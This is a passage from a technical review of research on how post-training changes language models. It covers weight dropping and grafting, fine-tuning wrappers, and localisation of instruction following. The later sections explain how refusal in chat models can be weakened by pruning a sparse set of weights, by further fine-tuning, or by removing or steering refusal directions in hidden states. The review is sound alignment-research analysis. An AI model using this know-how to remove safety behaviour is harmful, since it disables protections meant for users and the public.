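Suppose tuning raises one output of a matrix by 4, through 4,000 weight changes that contribute 0.001 each. Dropping 90% of the changes at random and scaling up the rest tenfold leaves about 400 contributions of 0.01 each, which again add up to about 4. The total varies with the random draw, but only by about 0.19 either way.

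Now suppose just four changes contribute 1 each. The expected total is still 4, but there is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that all four disappear and the total is 0. Otherwise it is at least 10. Preserving the expected output therefore preserves behaviour only if the useful part of the change is spread over many weights.

Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the change that tuning made to the weights of a range of 2023 models without a significant fall in performance. These included WizardLM for general requests, WizardMath for mathematics and WizardCoder for programming. WizardMath-70B still performed well with 99% of the change dropped, but the 7B and 13B versions did not. This difference between sizes makes sense because each output of a larger matrix adds up more terms, so random errors cancel out better.

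In WizardMath-7B, pruning at $p = 0.9$ without rescaling lowers the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the original tuned model and those of the pruned one to about 0.68. With rescaling, it stays above 0.95. The dropped 90% of the change therefore had an effect. Rescaling compensates for its loss by multiplying the surviving tenth by ten, which increases the norm of the whole change by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

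Keeping the largest changes worked worse than keeping random ones in most comparisons, especially at high drop rates. A random tenth of the changes works at least as well as the largest tenth, which shows considerable redundancy. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the random changes were rescaled and the largest ones were not. Rescaling the largest ones made the results much worse. At a drop rate of 70%, it lowered the 7B model's AlpacaEval score from 43.85 to 10.61. The largest 30% of changes presumably account for much more than 30% of the total effect, so dividing them by 0.3 overshoots.

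Random dropping also doesn't show which layers hold the important changes, because it keeps about a tenth of the changes in every layer. If the behaviour depended entirely on layers 1 to 8, the tenth that survived there could still be enough to produce it. The finding is evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on a few irreplaceable weights, but it could still depend on a few layers.

Dropping part of the change can also fail when the change is large. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a tuned version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. Most of WizardCoder's weights are within 0.0002 of Code Llama's, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues measured the change from Llama 2 instead and dropped just 10% of it, the score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.41 to 0.

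Yu and colleagues also dropped 10% of WizardLM-13B's weights, instead of the changes that tuning made to them, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 67.20 to 8.56. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge and that tuning only unlocks it.

That may be true, but the sizes of the disturbances could explain the contrast just as well. Dropping 90% of changes of 0.0002 and rescaling the rest disturbs each weight by about 0.0006. Dropping 10% of weights of 0.02 and rescaling the rest disturbs each by about 0.0067, or 11 times as much. A network would probably break under the larger disturbance wherever its knowledge came from.

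### Grafting a few thousand weights

A carefully chosen set of weights can be far smaller than a random tenth. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) copied small sets of tuned weights into a base model, a procedure they call grafting. Their method resembles the trainable dials of Shi and colleagues, except that each weight has its own on-off switch, and the switches together form a mask. They started with the weights that moved most during tuning, then adjusted the mask for 100 gradient steps to lower the task loss.

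Their main model was RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 that fills in blanks rather than writing replies. They tuned it separately on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For every task, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95% of the tuned model's accuracy. At such small sizes, grafting random weights or the weights that had changed most worked much worse than grafting the learned set.

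The 95% figure is a bit high because guessing alone would get part of the score. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy is 88.0% after tuning and 84.7% with the graft. Guessing gives 50%, so the graft recovers about 91% of the gain over guessing.

Searching for the mask is also a kind of training. The search doesn't retrain the weights, but it chooses from an enormous number of combinations, and one of them may solve the task even if the tuned model doesn't work that way. The random sets weren't chosen by a search, so a fairer control would shuffle the changes among the weights and then search for the best mask in the same way. The exact search method seems to matter less, since *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) controls the size of the mask with a penalty and gets similar results on 12 language tasks with the same model.

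Copying part of a tuned model into the base model and training only that part are different tests, as a comparison on RoBERTa shows. Training only the biases, the constants that its layers add to their outputs, gives 87.8% on QNLI, nearly as good as full tuning. But copying the biases from a fully tuned model into the base model works poorly. This suggests that full tuning puts most of the solution in other parameters, even though training the biases alone is enough to learn the task.

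The grafts also depend on the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they tuned on one task with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, they found no small graft that worked well. Adding a penalty on weight movement brought the small grafts back. This makes sense because Adam spreads movement more evenly across the weights. Since most language models are trained with AdamW, small grafts may not exist in typical instruct models.

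Panigrahi and colleagues tuned one model on eight tasks at once and found small grafts even with AdamW. Grafts for different tasks had very few weights in common, although those for similar tasks shared slightly more. A graft for one task mostly helped that task and similar ones, and combining the grafts for several tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks.

These results are consistent with random dropping. Because the change is redundant, many different subsets of it are enough, and a good search can find a very small one. But grafting doesn't show that the tuned model depends on those 8,500 weights. If other changes can have the same effect, restoring the base values of those weights might barely reduce performance. Picking one of a few labels is also much easier than writing a reply, so grafting gives little reason to expect that changing 0.01% of the weights would turn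 a base model into an assistant.

### A thin wrapper over an old skill

Pruning can also restore an ability that tuning seems to have erased. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting prompts asked for the letter a and 0.1% for b. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b, using strings in which b usually or always occurred exactly once more than a.

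The model could either learn to count b or keep counting a and add one. It did well only on test strings with the same pattern, which indicates that it mostly did the latter.

Jain and colleagues then searched for neurons whose removal would improve the model's ability to count "a". After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and weakened the new one. They call this kind of small addition from fine-tuning a "wrapper", and they could often trace it to components in the second half of the model.

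This is stronger evidence than most pruning results because random damage seldom improves a model. Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from hidden states, and found that the count of *a* was still present after fine-tuning. Probes alone would be weaker evidence, because information a probe can read may not affect the model's performance. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a probe could read a skill from a few hidden-state entries, but replacing up to 256 of those entries with their averages left the skill's accuracy unchanged in all 32 cases.

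In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues used models that write short children's stories from instructions. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they trained a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. At the start of this training, one of the fine-tuned models and the control each wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%, so the ability had evidently survived fine-tuning to some extent.

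It is less clear how far this applies to instruction tuning. A wrapper was likely in the letter-counting experiment because the old skill was nearly right, a simple shortcut fixed it, and the learning rate was low. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probes recovered less of the old skill when the model had rarely been trained to count b in pretraining. Instruction tuning uses varied requests and responses, which no single shortcut like "add one" would fit. Still, a wrapper in the second half of a model would resemble the handwritten rules that Hewitt and colleagues applied to a base model's output.

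### Moving tuned neurons into a base model

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct neuron-level test on actual pairs of base and instruct models. They copied the tuned weights of selected neurons or heads into the base model, and in a separate test disabled the selected components. They compared the results of both tests with those for randomly selected components. The instructions came from IFEval and were easy to check, such as writing entirely in capitals or avoiding commas.

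On the capitals task in Llama 3.2 3B, disabling a few middle-layer heads that stood out in activation patching did a lot of damage, but copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Disabling neurons in shallow layers did even more damage, and copying their tuned weights recovered much more of the behaviour. This is the main evidence for the study's interpretation that the heads only pass on a signal from earlier neurons.

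Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons by the changes to their input weights alone and to their output weights alone. The input weights gave nearly the same list as all the weights together, but the output weights did not. At least for these instructions, tuning seems to have changed when the neurons fire more than it changed what they add to the hidden state.

One reason for caution is that Sun and colleagues kept only the six IFEval tasks that gave a clear enough instruction direction in the hidden states, and these may also be the easiest tasks to locate. Another is that early neurons have the same structural advantage as the bottom layers in selective training.

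Their gradient shortcut for ranking neurons is also less accurate in larger models. It agrees with exact copying on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in Llama 2 13B. They relied on the shortcut because testing every neuron exactly in the 13B model took about 20 days of computing, compared with 28 seconds for the shortcut.

Disabling a fairly small set of the shallow neurons made performance on the capitals task collapse suddenly, although no single neuron was responsible. Disabling keystone neurons also causes sudden collapses. The main scores for these removals cover IFEval tasks, so testing factual knowledge after each removal would help show whether the model had only lost the ability to follow the instruction or had stopped working altogether.

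The copying tests give better evidence that the neurons are task-specific. The top neurons for different tasks have limited overlap. When Sun and colleagues copied 2,000 early neurons chosen for one task into the base model, performance usually improved most on that task and improved less on some of the others.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reach a similar conclusion from nine tasks in three instruction-tuned models. Switching off parts that matter for one task affected some other tasks but not all, and the effect often went in only one direction. Constraints on structure appeared in earlier layers than constraints on meaning. They argue that models follow instructions by coordinating many language skills rather than through a single mechanism. However, they did not compare the tuned models with their base models.

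## Refusal and safety behaviour in small sets of weights and directions

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusing looks simpler than following instructions in general, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline it, often with a stock phrase. Refusal is therefore a good candidate for a post-training behaviour that occupies a small part of the network.

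### A sparse set of weights in Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. About 3% of the weights met this criterion. They also split each weight matrix into a sum of one-direction matrices, called ranks, and about 2.5% of the ranks met it. Disabling either set greatly weakened refusal but only mildly lowered scores on general benchmarks. By contrast, disabling a random tenth of the weights harmed both refusal and general performance.

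Refusal also depends on weights outside the 3%. Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded the weights that mattered most for refusal because those weights also mattered for ordinary tasks. Some overlap is unavoidable, since recognising a request as harmful requires understanding it. Refusal and general ability overlapped less in the feed-forward blocks than in attention.

Information about harm was also widespread. For more than half of the attention heads in the 7B model, a simple classifier using information from that head alone could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But classifier accuracy was not the best guide to what refusal depended on, so a head can carry this information without contributing much to refusal.

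In another test, Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for refusal and trained the model further on ordinary, harmless requests. Refusal still weakened, and freezing helped only when the further training was very short and updated less than half of the weights.

Refusal did not survive even though nothing in the small set had changed, so it does not depend on that set alone. Suppose a frozen neuron adds 1 to a "refuse" score whenever the hidden state marks a request as harmful, and the model refuses if the score is above 0.5. Further training might stop an earlier layer from marking the request, or make a later layer subtract 1. In both cases the model no longer refuses, although the neuron's weights are unchanged. The set can therefore be necessary for refusal in the original model without being sufficient for it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways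 around the original mechanism.

Like other removal tests, these don't show which weights tuning changed. Because Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, we also can't tell from the results which stage matters more.

### Ten datasets, ten different sets

If safety has its own region, different collections of harmful requests should lead researchers to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods, including the one that Wei and colleagues used. They applied each method to ten datasets and divided the number of components in all ten resulting sets by the number in at least one. They then repeated the comparison after removing components that also mattered for general requests:

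| What the method selects | Overlap of the ten sets | Overlap without general components |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights (as in Wei and colleagues) | 0.28–0.72 | 0.15–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the results of the fourth method, which picks out a group of neighbouring middle layers. They conclude that a stable safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably.

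A ten-way overlap is a very strict measure, so these overlaps are weaker evidence against a common core than they seem. Suppose each set contains 100 weights, of which 80 are in all ten sets and 20 are unique to that set. Any two sets overlap by 80/120, or 0.67, but all ten overlap by only 80/280, or 0.29. Ten random sets would share almost nothing. The results for single weights and neurons are compatible with a substantial common core plus weights specific to each dataset, but the Mistral result is much harder to reconcile with such a core.

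The drop in the last column matters more. Much of the agreement between the sets evidently came from components that the model uses for all sorts of requests. The remaining components are the ones researchers would most like to call a safety region, but they also depend most on the choice of dataset.

Training can also change how concentrated safety behaviour is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that refusal in several Llama and Qwen chat models relies heavily on a small share of the attention heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. They then randomly switched off heads during training, so that no small group was always available. Afterwards, safe behaviour depended on many more heads, and the models remained about as useful. Refusal therefore does not require the concentration found in ordinary chat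 models.

### Estimating a direction and moving it between models

A behaviour that involves many weights can still depend on one direction in the hidden states, because many components can write to the same direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares such directions in base and tuned models, along with where the models store facts and what determines their confidence.

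Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in its developer's Instruct version and a version tuned only with SFT. Both SFT versions were trained on data from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu project, and neither was an intermediate checkpoint of the corresponding Instruct model. Comparing Tülu's SFT model with Meta's Instruct model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because their training data also differed.

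To estimate a direction for truthfulness, Du and colleagues ran a model on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. They averaged the hidden states $h(s)$ of each group at one layer and subtracted one average from the other:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

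If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), the direction $t$ is (2, 0), with a zero in the second entry because the two averages match there. A statement can then be classified as true if its hidden state extends far enough along $t$. Adding or subtracting $t$ while the model runs tests whether the direction also affects the answer.

A transfer test estimates the refusal direction in one model and uses it in the other. If the base model's direction works as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own, tuning has largely preserved it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the old direction would also stop working if tuning had merely rotated all the hidden states, a change that CKA ignores.

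### Facts and truthfulness change little

To map where facts affect the answer, Du and colleagues patched hidden states between pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched each token and layer of the false statement in turn and measured how far the model moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and Instruct models correlate at 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The SFT model's correlations with the base model are about as high. Results for Mistral are similar, except on one dataset where its SFT model performed so poorly that the map is of little use. One of the seven sets consists of facts from the Tülu training data, so the similarity isn't limited to topics outside the tuning data.

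The match is good evidence, though the correlations are this high partly because of the method. Patching either the city's name at the input or the last token after the last layer has to work in any model that can do the task. Du and colleagues also set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps have many identical entries. At individual points, the maps differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

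Hidden states from the base model almost always worked when patched into the tuned model, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

The base model's truthfulness direction transfers very well to the Instruct and SFT models. Each test used a direction estimated from five sets of statements to classify the statements in a sixth. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base direction classified 80.9–98.9% of statements correctly, depending on the set, compared with 82.5–98.8% for the model's own direction. The base direction did better than the model's own on three of the six sets in the Instruct model and on five of the six in the SFT model.

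Steering the answers also worked about equally well with either direction. On a set of scientific facts, the Instruct model's own direction achieved 62% of the largest possible shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and the base model's direction achieved 66%. Differences on the other five sets were just as small. This is stronger evidence than the classification result because it shows that the tuned model's later layers still respond to the base model's direction. However, the test covers only short factual statements, and a model that judges those well may still give false answers to open-ended questions.

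### The refusal direction changes more

Du and colleagues estimated a refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused when they added a direction to its hidden states:

| Model | No direction added | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
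|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1% | 59% | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction works poorly for inducing refusals in all three chat or Instruct models but surprisingly well in the SFT model, where it induces more refusals than in the base model it came from. The opposite test removes the direction to see whether refusals of harmful requests depend on it. Removing the base direction had no measurable effect on the SFT model and almost none on Llama Instruct. Removing the SFT model's own direction reduced its refusals only from 99% to 79%, so they evidently don't all depend on the estimated direction.

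Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. That is possible, but Tülu's data may instead have produced a different style of refusal from Meta's. Running the test on the Tülu 3 series, which has both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint, would better distinguish these explanations.

The contrast between truthfulness and refusal may also be partly due to how they were tested. Base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal" direction may mostly represent the harmful subject matter. The truthfulness tests used the same plain prompts for every model, whereas the refusal tests used chat templates for tuned models and improvised templates for base models. In Llama, the base and tuned refusal directions also came from different token positions. In Qwen and Gemma, they came from the same layer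 and token position but still transferred poorly, so the choice of token can't explain the whole difference.

Refusal directions transfer better from Instruct models to base models than the reverse. Du and colleagues discuss a 2024 post, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, in which Kissane and colleagues found that base models refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions from Instruct models also work in them. The later layers of a base model can apparently already turn the right signal into a refusal, much as some base models can use instruction vectors from their tuned versions. This suggests that one effect of tuning is to make the model produce that signal more reliably.

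### Confidence and entropy neurons

Tuned models usually assign different probabilities to their words than base models do. One possible cause is entropy neurons, which are in the last feed-forward block and alter a model's confidence without changing its ranking of possible next words. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard length before computing the word scores. An entropy neuron adds length in a direction that barely affects the scores, so the rescaling shrinks the rest of the hidden state. This narrows the gaps between scores and makes the model less certain.

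Du and colleagues used the weights to identify ten entropy neurons in each model. Base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral shared eight to ten of them, and the shared neurons had almost the same weight properties. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

The comparison rules out a large change in which neurons play this role, but not a change in how strongly they fire. Earlier layers could pass different hidden states to the same neurons, and this would not be visible in the last block's weights. Measuring the neurons' activations on the same text in both models, then swapping those activations between the models, would test this.

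### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction in the hidden states mediates refusal in chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports instead that whole cones of directions can control it. A cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $k$ basic directions at right angles to each other. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

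Five dimensions are still very few in a hidden state with thousands. The result contradicts the idea of a unique refusal direction, but it fits the broader claim that a small subspace can control refusal. The researchers found the cones by searching for directions that control refusal. As with small grafts of weights, finding them this way doesn't show that the model itself uses all of them.

Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by a different Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. The two directions had separate causal effects, and a model could represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it. A base model may recognise harm before it has learned to connect harm to refusal, which might explain why its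 direction transfers poorly in the experiments of Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues didn't estimate the two directions separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance in three tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides harmful requests, the prompts included some that asked for abilities the model lacks, some that left out necessary information, and some that treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

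When Joad and colleagues added any one of these directions, the model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Directions from prompts about the model's humanity made the model stress that it was not human, while those from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found evidence of a core set of features shared across directions, along with others specific to one subject or style. They therefore describe refusal as one control with several internal components, which partly reconciles the single-direction claim with the later work.

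The cosine similarities alone are weak evidence for a common core. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless pool were three unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting the harmless average from each refusal average would give two directions with a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The steering results are better evidence, especially since randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. But at the reported strengths, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which makes differences between the directions hard to see.

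Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined a fair share of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities, so at least some of those refusals must depend on something else.

### Safety subspaces and general learning

A direction in the hidden states can be distinct even if no part of the weights is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied both the weights and the hidden states of five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the base weights from the tuned ones and found the main directions of the change in each weight matrix. Then they trained the tuned models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful responses, and tested whether the harmful updates had a special relation to those directions.

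Harmful and useful updates had about the same share of their squared change in the main directions, and an equal number of random directions captured just as much. However, keeping only the part of an update along the main directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part, for both mathematics and harmful behaviour. When the training data mixed the two, removing the main directions reduced mathematical ability as well as harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to training in general along these directions.

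They also compared the updates with each other. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of two updates, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. If safety had its own region, the update that taught safe behaviour should overlap most with the one that undid it. Instead, in the developers' aligned models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. Those two updates started from the same model and came from the same researchers' training runs, which may account for some of the overlap.

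That explanation doesn't work for a second set of models, which Ponkshe and colleagues made by fine-tuning base models only on safe responses. In those models, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematical one. They got consistent results in a model whose safety training used only DPO, so the lack of a distinct safety subspace doesn't seem specific to either SFT or preference tuning.

Their evidence from hidden states is less convincing. The hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as a sign that safety also has no distinct subspace in hidden states. But their measure compares the directions with the largest values, while other researchers estimate refusal directions from averages. Suppose harmful and harmless requests both vary between −10 and 10 along the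 same hundred directions, but the harmful ones are always 2 higher along one further direction. The two groups share the same main directions, but their values along the further direction separate them perfectly. A refusal direction can therefore exist even if the main subspaces overlap completely.

Developers can also build a small safety subspace. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to pick a subspace and restricts LoRA training to it. Gemma 2 9B trained this way reached a safety rate of 99.6%, against 98.2% for the official instruction-tuned version, with little loss of general ability. A small subspace is evidently enough to learn safe behaviour, but as with training a single layer, that doesn't mean ordinary tuning puts the behaviour there.

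### Comparing refusal with instruction following

Adding one direction can make a tuned model refuse every harmless request in a test, while the instruction vectors of Davidson and colleagues recovered only part of the effect of a written instruction. This difference may not mean that refusal is more localised, because the refusal test was easier to pass. Du and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so the direction only had to change the opening words. An instruction vector had to make the model answer a new question correctly.

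Du and colleagues left instruction following out of their comparison because they found it hard to define and test in a base model. A fairer comparison for refusal would be another narrow behaviour, such as writing in capitals. For that instruction, Sun and colleagues also found a fairly small set of neurons whose removal made performance collapse. Refusal may therefore be easier to locate than instruction following as a whole, but no more localised than other single instructions.
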